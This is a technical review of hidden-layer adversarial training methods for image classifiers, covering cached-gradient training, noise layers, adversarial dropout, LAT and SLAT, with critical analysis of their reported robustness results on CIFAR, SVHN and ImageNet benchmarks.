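Sankaranarayanan and colleagues measured robustness by training networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or dropout and attacking the input pixels with FGSM. They included a variant that perturbs the hidden layers with gradients from the current image instead of the previous one.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 | Training time |
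|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 34.7% | 1× |
| FGSM on pixels | 88.7% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.1% | 2× |
| Hidden layers, current image's gradients | 90.9% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 2× |
| Hidden layers, cached gradients | 91.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 68.4% | 1× |
| Cached gradients plus clean loss | 91.5% | 86.1% | 75.7% | 64.8% | 2× |

All the hidden-layer methods beat pixel training on clean images, and all fell behind it as the attack grew stronger. The cached-gradient method never showed the network a perturbed image, yet it doubled the accuracy of ordinary training at ε = 0.1. It was slightly ahead of FGSM training at ε = 0.02 but 8.7 points behind at ε = 0.1.

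In the last row, using the current image's gradients instead of cached ones gave 5.1 points more robustness and 0.6 points less clean accuracy. This comparison is fairer than the one between 69.9% for the current image's gradients and 68.4% for cached ones, because the variant that scored 69.9% included the clean loss.

### The singular-value explanation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues explained the trade-off with a smaller experiment. They trained three networks with two hidden layers on grayscale CIFAR-10 images, one ordinarily (39.5% clean accuracy), one with FGSM (40.5%) and one with cached gradients (43.3%). For each test image they computed the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden outputs with respect to the pixels. A small pixel change δ moves the hidden outputs by approximately Jδ.

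The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest is 10 and another is 0.5, a pixel change of length 0.1 moves the hidden outputs by 1 when it lies along the first direction and by 0.05 when it lies along the other. A network whose singular values are all small barely reacts to small changes, including those chosen by an attacker, but it may also barely react to differences that distinguish a cat from a dog.

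Sankaranarayanan and colleagues averaged the 50 largest singular values over the test set. These values fell off faster with both forms of adversarial training than in the ordinary network. FGSM training reduced them in every direction, while training with cached gradients mainly reduced the smaller ones and left the leading ones large. They interpret the leading directions as carrying the variation that classification depends on. Keeping these directions would preserve clean accuracy but also leave the network sensitive to attacks along them.

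This fits the results, though it is a correlation from three small networks. The Jacobian also describes a network's behavior only very close to an image. It is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes if single-step training has produced the sharp curvature that Tramèr and colleagues found.

To confirm the ranking, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated FGSM perturbations from each of the three networks and tested the ordinary network on all of them. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy was 0.03% on its own perturbations, 6.05% on those from the cached-gradient network and 12.47% on those from the FGSM-trained network. The test measures how well each network's perturbations transfer to the ordinary network, but they took the results to mean that the FGSM-trained network was the most robust and the ordinary one the least. The ordinary network's own perturbations have an obvious advantage in this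 test, and a network with masked gradients would also produce perturbations that transfer badly, even if it were not robust.

### Stronger attacks

Every robustness figure so far comes from FGSM, which is too weak an attack to justify calling a network "extremely robust", as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did. Even their ordinary network kept 34.7% accuracy at the largest budget, an ε of 0.1. The size of that budget is also uncertain because they standardized the images. It is about 26 of the 255 brightness levels if ε applies to raw pixel values, but only about 6 if it applies to standardized ones.

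*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* later included the cached-gradient method in a test with multi-step attacks at a budget of 8/255. These were transfer attacks, which means that the adversarial examples came from other networks. A separate white-box test, where the attack uses the defended network's own gradients, left the cached-gradient method out. The figures for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 are:

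| Training | Clean | PGD, transferred | PGD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Single-step on pixels | 86.1% | 80.3% | 8.1% |
| PGD on pixels | 83.1% | 85.5% | 41.4% |
| Cached gradients | 84.4% | 79.2% | Not reported |

The 79.2% is less impressive when compared with the rows above it. Single-step pixel training did about as well against transferred examples but fell to 8.1% against white-box PGD, so the transferred examples were evidently easy to resist. The PGD-trained network even scored higher on them than on clean images, which is strange for an attack and casts some doubt on the whole column.

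On ResNet-18, the cached-gradient method did much worse than single-step pixel training. Its accuracy was 58.3% against 83.6% under transferred PGD, and 33.0% against 77.7% under MI-FGSM, a multi-step attack with momentum. The 33.0% is only an upper bound on its robustness at this budget, and white-box PGD would probably reduce its accuracy much further.

In these runs the cached-gradient method lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points on VGG-16 and 4.2 on ResNet-18, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had reported gains for similar networks. A larger perturbation in these runs could explain the difference. If so, the settings that improve clean accuracy may be milder than the ones tested here and protect less against attacks.

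### Adversarial noise layers

You and colleagues kept the idea of perturbing every layer but computed the gradient from the current batch. With h for a layer's activations, g for the gradient with respect to them and s(h) for their standard deviation, the added noise is

η = r · s(h) · g / ‖g‖∞

where r is a random number between 0 and ε, drawn anew so that the strength varies during training. Unlike the sign rule, this gives a unit with a small gradient a small perturbation. It also ties the budget to the size of the activations, so inflating them brings no advantage. On VGG-16 the noise reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 7.47% to 6.53% without the factor s(h) and to 5.91% with it.

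Fresh gradients require a second forward and backward pass, so You and colleagues also built a cheaper version that stores gradients by class. A cat image then receives a gradient from an earlier cat. This is the opposite of the advice from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who wanted gradients from a different class, and the similarity measurements favor it. The errors were:

| Source of the gradient | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 |
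|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7.81% | 8.45% | 31.9% |
| Previous batch | 7.35% | 5.90% | 28.6% |
| Same class, cached | 6.32% | 5.46% | 27.8% |
| Current batch | 6.19% | 5.35% | 27.3% |

You and colleagues almost certainly copied the previous-batch errors from the 2017 paper, because they match its accuracies to the last digit. They added random crops to their own training, but the crops may not explain much, because their networks without perturbations came within 0.3 points of the earlier baselines. The new methods also changed the scaling and randomness of the noise, so the table can't show how much the choice of class contributes.

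Reversing the noise, so that it lowers the loss, made networks generalize poorly. One VGG-16 network reached 99.6% accuracy on its training images but no more than 45.69% on test images. You et al. thought that this noise stops the network from learning distinct features. A simple explanation would be that the noise depends on the correct label, so it gives away the answer during training but is absent at test time.

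The robustness test again used only FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 33.8% for ordinary training, 53.9% for FGSM training on pixels, 55.8% with class-cached noise and 61.0% with fresh noise. Hidden-layer noise beat pixel training, the reverse of the 2017 ranking. But You and colleagues also added the noise to the pixels, so the test did not isolate the effect of hidden-layer noise.

### Adversarial dropout

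*Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2017) searches for the most damaging set of hidden units to switch off, instead of adding noise. The search starts from a random dropout mask, a list of zeros and ones, and may change only a limited share of its entries. Without this limit, it could disconnect a whole layer and leave nothing to train. The algorithm estimates a unit's effect as its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, h_i · ∂L/∂h_i. It goes through the units in decreasing order of effect, switching off those that support the correct answer and switching on those that work against it, until it reaches the limit. As with ordinary dropout, inflating the activations does not help the network.

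On MNIST, Park and colleagues applied this to the final hidden layer, which Goodfellow and colleagues had advised against perturbing. The error averaged 0.46% over eight runs, compared with 0.53% for ordinary dropout and 0.51% for adversarial training on the pixels. The gain over dropout is small, about seven fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits, but larger than the variation between runs. Updating the lower layers could help here, and so could using a mask, which can remove an activation but can't push it past zero.

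A second version needs no labels. It looks for the mask that most changes the network's prediction, then trains the network to give the same answer under both masks. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) also describes a variant for convolutional networks that drops whole feature maps instead of single units. Park and colleagues didn't test robustness to pixel attacks, but they combined the label-free version with adversarial perturbations of the input. With labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, the combination had an error of 9.22%, lower than either method alone.

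## Fine-tuning robust classifiers against hidden-layer attacks

The developers of the cached-gradient and noise-layer networks started from ordinary training and tested mainly with single-step attacks. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Sinha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) started with networks that already had some resistance to PGD and used hidden-layer perturbations to make them more robust. It also introduced the name "latent adversarial training". The order of the authors changed between the preprint and the conference version, so other papers also cite it as Kumari et al. or Singh et al.

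### Attacking the upper part of a robust network

Sinha and colleagues first trained networks against PGD on the pixels, using the code Mądry's group had released. They then split each network into hᵢ and gᵢ at several evenly spaced layers i. For each split they ran PGD on the activations and measured how often gᵢ still gave the right class.

They set the hidden budget from the pixel attack. For every test image they found a PGD example x_adv, and recorded how far it moved the most affected unit at layer i. The budget is the average over the test set:

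εᵢ = mean over x of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x_adv)‖∞

With these budgets, the sub-networks gᵢ were less accurate under attack on every dataset than the whole network was under a pixel attack. Accuracy generally fell as the split moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers before the class scores. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pixel training leaves the hidden layers highly vulnerable to small perturbations.

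Some of this result follows from how they set the budget. If the pixel attack moves an image's activations by no more than εᵢ, a hidden-layer attacker can copy it by adding the same displacement, hᵢ(x_adv) − hᵢ(x), directly to the activations. So whenever the pixel attack fools f on such an image, some permitted hidden perturbation also fools gᵢ, and gᵢ can't be more robust than f on these images.

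The hidden-layer attacker also has far more freedom. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and a pixel attack moves one of them by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.05. The hidden attack's budget is then 0.5, so it may move all 1,000 units by that much. If the next layer adds the units up with weights of magnitude m, the pixel attack can change the sum by at most about 50m, while the hidden attack can change it by up to 500m. Permitted pixel changes may be unable to produce most of the states within that budget, which is the false alarm in the earlier two-pixel example. The sub-networks' low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a flaw that an attacker who controls only the pixels could exploit.

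The budget is too small for other images. εᵢ is the mean displacement, although Sinha and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. If pixel attacks move the activations of one image by 0.2 and those of another by 0.6, the budget is 0.4, and the second image's adversarial activations lie outside it. PGD also optimizes for the highest loss rather than the largest displacement, so other permitted pixel changes may move the activations further. Even perfect robustness within εᵢ would therefore not guarantee robustness to pixel attacks.

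The rule has one clear advantage over a fixed budget. The displacements that set the budget grow with the activations, so the network gains nothing from inflating its activations.

*Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (2023) similarly argues that pixel training never trains a network sufficiently on perturbations aimed at its intermediate layers. It proposes penalizing the distance between an image's features and the center of their cluster.

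### The Lipschitz argument

To explain why robust sub-networks should help the whole network, Sinha and colleagues used Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant L_f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x + ν) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f ‖ν‖

holds for every change ν, so it measures how much f can stretch a change to its input. If h stretches a change by at most L_h, and g stretches the result by at most L_g, the two together stretch it by at most the product:

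L_f ≤ L_g · L_h

Making g less sensitive lowers the right-hand side, and Sinha and colleagues inferred that robust sub-networks make the whole network more robust.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on L_f, which can be far above the true value. Let h(x) = (10x₁, 0.1x₂) and g(a) = 0.1a₁ + 10a₂. Both functions have Lipschitz constants of about 10, so the bound on L_f is about 100. But f(x) = g(h(x)) = x₁ + x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of only about 1.4, because the direction that h stretches has little effect on g. In a case like this, lowering L_g could improve the bound a great deal with little effect on f.

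Training can also lower L_g by scaling up the activations, but this raises L_h by the same factor and leaves their product unchanged. A small L_f isn't enough for robustness either, because dividing all the class scores by 10 divides L_f by 10 without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images. A Lipschitz constant protects an image when it is small compared with the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest.

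The conference version adds the caveat that a network robust to pixel attacks may still have sub-networks that are not robust. This is a substantial concession, because it means that finding such sub-networks does not show that the network has room to improve.

Sinha and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants. They added random noise to each test input, took the largest ratio of output change to input change for each input, and averaged these over the test set. The whole network had a lower average after PGD training than after ordinary training, but the sub-networks showed no such pattern. They read this as further evidence of vulnerability in the hidden layers. However, random noise tends to miss the direction in which a network's output changes fastest, so the estimates are probably too low, by amounts that could differ between layers.

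### Two attacks in every training step

The training method takes a finished PGD-trained network and a chosen layer m, then repeats four steps on each batch:

1. Run PGD on the pixels and compute the loss on the resulting images, L_pixel.
2. Compute the activations of the clean images at layer m, and set the hidden budget from the displacement that the pixel attack caused in this batch.
3. Run PGD on those activations within the budget, and compute the loss on the perturbed activations, L_hidden.
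4. Update the weights to reduce ω · L_pixel + (1 − ω) · L_hidden.

The best value of ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which gives the hidden-layer loss four times the weight of the pixel loss. Both terms use modified images. Fine-tuning took one pass through the training data for SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), five for CIFAR-100, and two for the other datasets.

Continued training can improve a network by itself, so Sinha and colleagues compared their method with two controls that ran for the same number of passes through the data. The first continued adversarial training on the pixels. The second followed the four steps above but used Gaussian noise instead of the worst-case hidden perturbation. The controls did not match the method in computation, since the first runs one PGD search per batch and the method adds a second at the hidden layer that takes less computation.

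The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader classes.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel training | 46.19% | 87.27% |
| | Gaussian noise | 46.41% | 87.31% |
| | LAT | 53.04% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel training | 22.21% | 60.38% |
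| | Gaussian noise | 21.86% | 60.27% |
| | LAT | 26.41% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | Pixel training | 53.52% | 91.88% |
| | Gaussian noise | 53.96% | 92.45% |
| | LAT | 59.97% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Pixel training | 16.04% | 91.83% |
| | Gaussian noise | 17.32% | 91.59% |
| | LAT | 20.11% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | Pixel training | 92.92% | 98.40% |
| | Gaussian noise | 92.16% | 98.28% |
| | LAT | 93.31% | 98.38% |

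The gain in robust accuracy over continued pixel training was 6.9 points on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on SVHN and about 4 on CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet. On MNIST it was 0.4 points, or 39 more digits out of 10,000, which could be chance. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10 in 2015, when hidden-layer training hurt both kinds of accuracy. Sinha and colleagues kept a pixel loss in the objective, tied the budget to real pixel attacks and started from a robust network, all of which may have contributed to the different result.

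On most of the datasets, Gaussian noise had almost no effect, so the hidden perturbation had to be adversarial to help. On Restricted ImageNet, however, noise accounted for 1.3 of the 4.1 points gained.

The effect on clean accuracy is less encouraging than the abstract's "minor improvement in test accuracy" suggests. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on the two CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10 that is 53 images out of 10,000, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Clean accuracy barely changed on MNIST. On SVHN it ended slightly below both controls but above the 91.13% measured before fine-tuning. On Restricted ImageNet it fell by 2 points, about half the gain in robustness.

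### Choosing the layer

Sinha and colleagues reported results for the best-performing layer on each dataset, which was layer 11 for CIFAR-10, layer 7 for CIFAR-100 and layer 2 for MNIST. These numbers indicate relative depth and don't correspond one to one with the architecture's layers. They measured robust accuracy on the test images, and the preprint describes no separate validation set for choosing the layer. Selecting the best of several test results favors their method over continued pixel training, which has no layer to choose and so produces only one result.

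A further experiment suggests that the bias is small on CIFAR-10. At each training step, the algorithm picked one of layers 5, 7, 9 and 11 at random. Under the standard 10-step PGD test, robust accuracy was 53.50%, compared with 53.84% for layer 11 alone. Clean accuracy was 87.31%, essentially the same as the controls. So the robustness gain did not depend on finding the right layer, but the gain in clean accuracy disappeared. The experiment covers only one dataset and four fairly deep layers.

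When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned one layer at a time, robustness to pixel attacks rose with the depth of the layer and then fell for the last few. They connected this with their diagnosis that sub-networks become more fragile with depth until the last few layers, so training on the most fragile layer would help most. The two curves have similar shapes, but Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for poor results at the last hidden layer would also predict a decline near the end. They argued that too little of the network remains above that layer to learn resistance. The best layer differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even though the networks had the same architecture apart from the output layer, so the best depth can't depend on the design alone.

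Sinha and colleagues say that robustness increased with ω and then leveled off, at which point clean accuracy began to fall. But in the algorithm as written, ω = 1 removes the hidden-layer loss and leaves only continued pixel training, which scored just 47.12% under 10-step PGD. Either robustness falls sharply at some point before ω reaches 1, or ω has a different meaning in that experiment.

### The choice of hidden attack

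Multi-step PGD was important for finding the hidden perturbation. When Sinha and colleagues replaced it with a single FGSM step, changing only the hidden attack and still running PGD on the pixels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.83%, and clean accuracy was 87.26%. Robust accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with continued pixel training under the same test, compared with 6.7 points higher for the multi-step version.

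The choice of norm mattered much less. Replacing the ℓ∞ budget at the hidden layer with a Euclidean one gave 53.46% robust and 88.02% clean accuracy. (The preprint prints these two figures in the opposite order, which can't be right.) The Euclidean budget removes one of the stranger features of the original rule, which let the attacker move every unit by the maximum amount at once. The small difference in results suggests that the exact shape of the hidden budget isn't critical.

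### Attacks without gradients

Sinha and colleagues also ran attacks that gradient masking would not stop. In a transfer test, with perturbations from a separate adversarially trained network, the fine-tuned network did better than the pixel-trained baseline over a range of budgets.

Two other attacks estimate the gradient by querying the network. SPSA compares the outputs for small random changes in opposite directions, and the bandit attack improves its estimates by assuming that gradients are similar from one step to the next and across neighboring pixels. At a budget of 12/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

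| Attack | Pixel training | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 25.64% | 35.37% |
| SPSA | 46.65% | 51.55% |

The advantage of 5 to 10 points over the baseline is at least about as large as under white-box PGD. If fine-tuning had only masked the gradients, the advantage should have shrunk or vanished.

### Reaching the hidden weakness through the pixels

If the hidden layers have weaknesses that pixel changes can reach, an attack aimed at those layers should find adversarial images that PGD misses. Sinha and colleagues built such an attack, called Latent Attack. It has two stages:

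1. Perturb the activations at a chosen layer until the upper part of the network g makes a mistake. This gives a target, h(x) + Δ.
2. Search within the pixel budget for a change μ that brings h(x + μ) as close as possible to the target.

The algorithm then repeats both stages from the new image. The second stage matters most because the first can yield target activations that no image within the budget produces. The search then stops at the closest activations it can find, which may not fool the network.

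The attack was about as strong as PGD against PGD-trained networks. The figures below give the networks' accuracy under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | PGD | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% |

Only the MNIST result is a clear improvement. On the CIFAR datasets, the results differ by at most 14 images out of 10,000, even though Latent Attack runs two inner searches in every round and 10-step PGD is not a demanding standard.

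The choice of layer is more informative than the accuracies. The reported results are for the best layers, which were the first for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and the second for CIFAR-10. This is surprising because, according to the diagnosis, fragility increases with depth over most of the network, so an attack through the deeper layers should have had the most to exploit. The most likely explanation is that an attacker who can only make small changes to the image can't reach many of the damaging states in deep layers. The second stage could also be a poor optimizer when many layers lie between the pixels and the target, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *LAFEAT*, by Yu, Gao and Xu, later used hidden features in a different way to build a stronger pixel attack.

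This leaves the training method's success without a good explanation. Fine-tuning on hidden perturbations improved resistance to pixel attacks, but Latent Attack gives little evidence that it did so by fixing weaknesses that pixel attacks had been able to exploit. The hidden perturbations may instead act as a regularizer. A network that must classify correctly over a large region of hidden states needs wide margins, and wide margins also help against the smaller set of states that pixel changes produce.

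### AutoAttack's retest

Sinha and colleagues released their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network, and Croce and Hein included it in their large retest of published defenses under the name Kumari. AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, reduced its robust accuracy from the reported 53.04% to 49.12%. APGD-CE, one of the attacks in the ensemble, reduced it to 51.80% on its own.

A drop of 3.9 points is ordinary. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points in the same retest, while several defenses lost more than 20. That network is also the best available baseline for measuring the effect of the fine-tuning, because it has the same architecture (WideResNet-34-10) and nearly the same clean accuracy as the network that Sinha and colleagues started from (87.14% against 87.25%). The last column of the table shows a ResNet-50 from the Robustness software library, also trained with ordinary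 PGD on pixels.

| Attack | LAT, WideResNet-34-10 | Pixel training, WideResNet-34-10 | Pixel training, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.80% | 87.14% | 87.03% |
| APGD-CE | 51.80% | 44.75% | 51.72% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 49.15% | 44.28% | 49.32% |
| Targeted FAB | 49.54% | 44.75% | 49.81% |
| Square Attack | 58.20% | 53.10% | 58.12% |
| AutoAttack | 49.12% | 44.04% | 49.25% |

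The fine-tuned network is 5.1 points more robust than the matching WideResNet. In the original comparison with continued pixel training, the gain was 6.9 points, so about three-quarters of it remains. That fraction is approximate because the baselines in the two comparisons differ, but the fine-tuned network is more robust under each of the four attacks. Square Attack is much less successful than the gradient attacks on all three networks, as expected if none of them relies on gradient masking.

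The ResNet-50, trained without hidden-layer perturbations, is within 0.3 points of the fine-tuned network under every attack, though its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower. Some combination of architecture and training settings therefore added about as much robustness as the hidden-layer fine-tuning. This doesn't refute the original experiment, where continued pixel training from the same starting point gained nothing. But it suggests that the starting network was further from the limits of ordinary adversarial training than that result implied, and that some of the 5-point gain might disappear with a better-tuned baseline. Neither paper applied the hidden-layer fine-tuning to the ResNet-50, which would have been the obvious test.

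Sinha and colleagues presented their result as state of the art against PGD. But on the same WideResNet architecture, a method called TRADES reached 53.08% under AutoAttack at an almost identical budget of 0.031. TRADES also perturbs only the pixels, but trains the network to give similar outputs for the clean and the perturbed image. Its robust accuracy was 4 points higher than the fine-tuned network's, and its clean accuracy of 84.92% was about 3 points lower.

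## Single-step hidden-layer perturbations for cheaper adversarial training

Sinha and colleagues needed a PGD-trained network before they could start fine-tuning, and PGD training is slow. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used hidden-layer perturbations to avoid PGD altogether. They wanted to make fast single-step training on pixels reliable.

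Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so seven-step PGD training runs eight pairs of passes per batch, compared with two for FGSM training. In Park and Lee's timings on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, seven-step PGD training took 383 minutes and FGSM training took about 100. On Tiny ImageNet, PGD took 52 hours and FGSM took 13.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works at first, but then the network's robustness to multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, usually within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while it still resists FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020.

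Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then retrained the network, saving a checkpoint every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Monitoring clean accuracy would not have revealed the collapse, because it rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 batches apart while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

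This is a sudden version of the masking that Tramèr and colleagues found in networks trained on single-step attacks. FGSM tests only one point at the edge of the budget, and training can lower the loss there while leaving it high in between. Suppose that a step of t/255 along the attack direction gives a loss of

0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t²

The loss rises to 1.8 at t = 4 and falls back to 0.2 at t = 8. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM steps directly to t = 8, where the loss is no higher than on the clean image, and misses the peak at t = 4. PGD takes shorter steps, so it can find the peak.

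*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. It resisted FGSM steps of 6/255, but smaller steps of 2/255 fooled it.

Once the network has collapsed, further training does little to repair it. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, it gives gradient descent almost no signal to return to the robust weights.

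A collapsed network can even classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. One possible reason is that the perturbation contains information about the correct label, as You and colleagues' reversed noise may have done. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that the network overfits to the perturbation as it would to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that produces a chosen output. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse, the network had almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

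### The SLAT algorithm

Park and Lee's method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), perturbs the pixels and several hidden layers at once. Write h₀ for the image, h_k for the activations at layer k, and K for the set of layers to perturb, including the pixels. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the clean images forward, compute the loss L, and run one backward pass to get the gradient ∇_{h_k} L at every layer in K.
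2. For each of these layers, compute the perturbation δ_k = η_k · sign(∇_{h_k} L), where η_k is its size.
3. Run the same images forward again, adding each δ_k when the computation reaches layer k.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed result and update the weights to reduce it.

Like the cached-gradient method, SLAT gets the hidden gradients without extra computation. It needs one more forward and backward pass than that method, but it perturbs each image using that image's own gradients. Training on CIFAR-10 took 104.6 minutes, 4% longer than with FGSM.

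In the main experiments, Park and Lee perturbed the pixels and the features at the end of each of the first two of the network's four blocks. They used η = 8/255 in all three places and saw no need to tune it for each layer, although the same value could be a large perturbation for one layer and a small one for another.

### A penalty on gradients

To first order, SLAT adds a penalty on the gradients at the perturbed layers. Let J_k be the Jacobian of the last hidden layer's activations with respect to h_k. A small perturbation δ_k moves the last hidden layer by about J_k δ_k, and several perturbations together move it by about Σ J_k δ_k. If u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden layer, the loss changes by about

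uᵀ Σ J_k δ_k = Σ (J_kᵀ u)ᵀ δ_k = Σ (∇_{h_k} L)ᵀ δ_k

The last step is the chain rule. Now substitute SLAT's choice of δ_k. A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so each term becomes η_k times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is its ℓ1 norm:

L_SLAT ≈ L + Σ η_k ‖∇_{h_k} L‖₁

For example, if a layer's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and η = 0.03, the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The loss rises by about 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. Training can reduce this extra loss by making the gradient smaller.

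Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients keep the loss close to linear, which is the condition under which a single FGSM step finds a damaging perturbation. For a small change v at some layer, the main error in a linear approximation is proportional to vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They replace H with ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at that layer, and get

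vᵀHv ≈ (v·g)² ≤ ‖v‖₂² ‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖v‖₂² ‖g‖₁²

A smaller ℓ1 norm therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

Both parts of this argument are weakest where catastrophic overfitting occurs. The penalty formula drops all higher-order terms, so it is accurate only if the loss is already nearly linear over the perturbation. FGSM training has a penalty of the same form, η₀‖∇ₓL‖₁, but still suffers catastrophic overfitting.

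The replacement for the Hessian can only represent a loss that curves upward or not at all, because (v·g)² can't be negative. In the example above, the second derivative is −0.2 everywhere, but the approximation gives 0.64 at the clean image and 0 at the peak. FGSM can step over a peak only if the loss curves downward somewhere along the step, so the approximation leaves out the curvature that makes FGSM fail.

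Park and Lee's measurements are more convincing than the derivation. After training, SLAT's gradients had smaller ℓ1 norms than those of the other methods at all three perturbed layers. A network can shrink its hidden gradients by scaling up its activations, but this doesn't change the pixel gradients, which were also smaller. In plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 images, SLAT's loss was almost linear along the attack direction, while the loss of FGSM-trained networks was highly curved.

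### Accuracy and training time

Park and Lee retrained the competing methods on the same architecture. GradAlign penalizes differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. Free training uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and YOPO also merges the attack with the weight updates. FGSM with checkpoints tests several step sizes, and random-start FGSM begins from a random point within the budget. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

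| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383 |
| GradAlign | 82.88% | 46.22% | 298 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 105 |
| Free training | 76.57% | 41.02% | 119 |
| FGSM with checkpoints | 89.32% | 39.38% | 121 |
| YOPO | 82.35% | 32.79% | 63 |
| Random-start FGSM | 90.76% | 0.44% | 100 |
| FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 101 |

SLAT was 4 points less robust than PGD training, but it had about 1 point more clean accuracy and took 27% of the time. GradAlign was 1.6 points more robust than SLAT but took almost three times as long.

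The pattern was similar on harder datasets, except that the advantage in clean accuracy disappeared. On CIFAR-100, SLAT's robust accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 26.0% for PGD and 24.1% for GradAlign, while both forms of FGSM fell to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy was 16.4% for SLAT, 18.8% for PGD and 18.3% for GradAlign.

SLAT's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Switching the attack from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for the PGD-trained network.

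An ablation links the improvement to the hidden perturbations. Without them, SLAT is ordinary FGSM training, which had 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Shortening the FGSM step by a tenth raised accuracy only to 3.09%. Adding hidden perturbations to random-start FGSM raised its accuracy from 3.9% to 44.95%, but SLAT without the random start reached 47.06%. Park and Lee attribute the difference to computing gradients at a randomly shifted image, whereas their derivation assumes the original image.

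The ablation has no run with random noise in the hidden layers, a control that Sinha and colleagues had included in their fine-tuning study. Noise might also stop the network from overfitting to one exact perturbation, so the experiment can't show that the hidden perturbations needed to be adversarial.

It is also uncertain whether SLAT stays stable beyond the 30 epochs for which Park and Lee trained it. They reproduced the published robustness of random-start FGSM with its original settings, but the method collapsed when they extended training to 30 epochs. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) extended training to 200 epochs, and both random-start FGSM and GradAlign collapsed. That test used a GradAlign penalty weight of 0.2, which had also failed for Park and Lee before they settled on 1.0.

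### Which layers to perturb

Park and Lee then varied which of the four blocks they perturbed on CIFAR-10. They perturbed the pixels in every run.

| Perturbed blocks, plus the pixels | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two (SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
| Last two | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four | 81.41% | 47.3% | 43.58% |

Perturbing only the two deepest blocks did not prevent the collapse. Perturbing all four did, but clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with only the first two perturbed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 1 point lower, although accuracy under PGD was slightly higher. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that the deep perturbations were big enough to affect training, so they probably didn't fail to prevent collapse because they were too small.

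Park and Lee conjectured that training needs to restore local linearity mainly in the early sub-networks. A sub-network here is everything from a given layer to the output, so the one that starts at the first block contains the one that starts at the third. Making the loss nearly linear in the first block's activations constrains all the layers above, while doing so only at the third block leaves the layers below it unconstrained.

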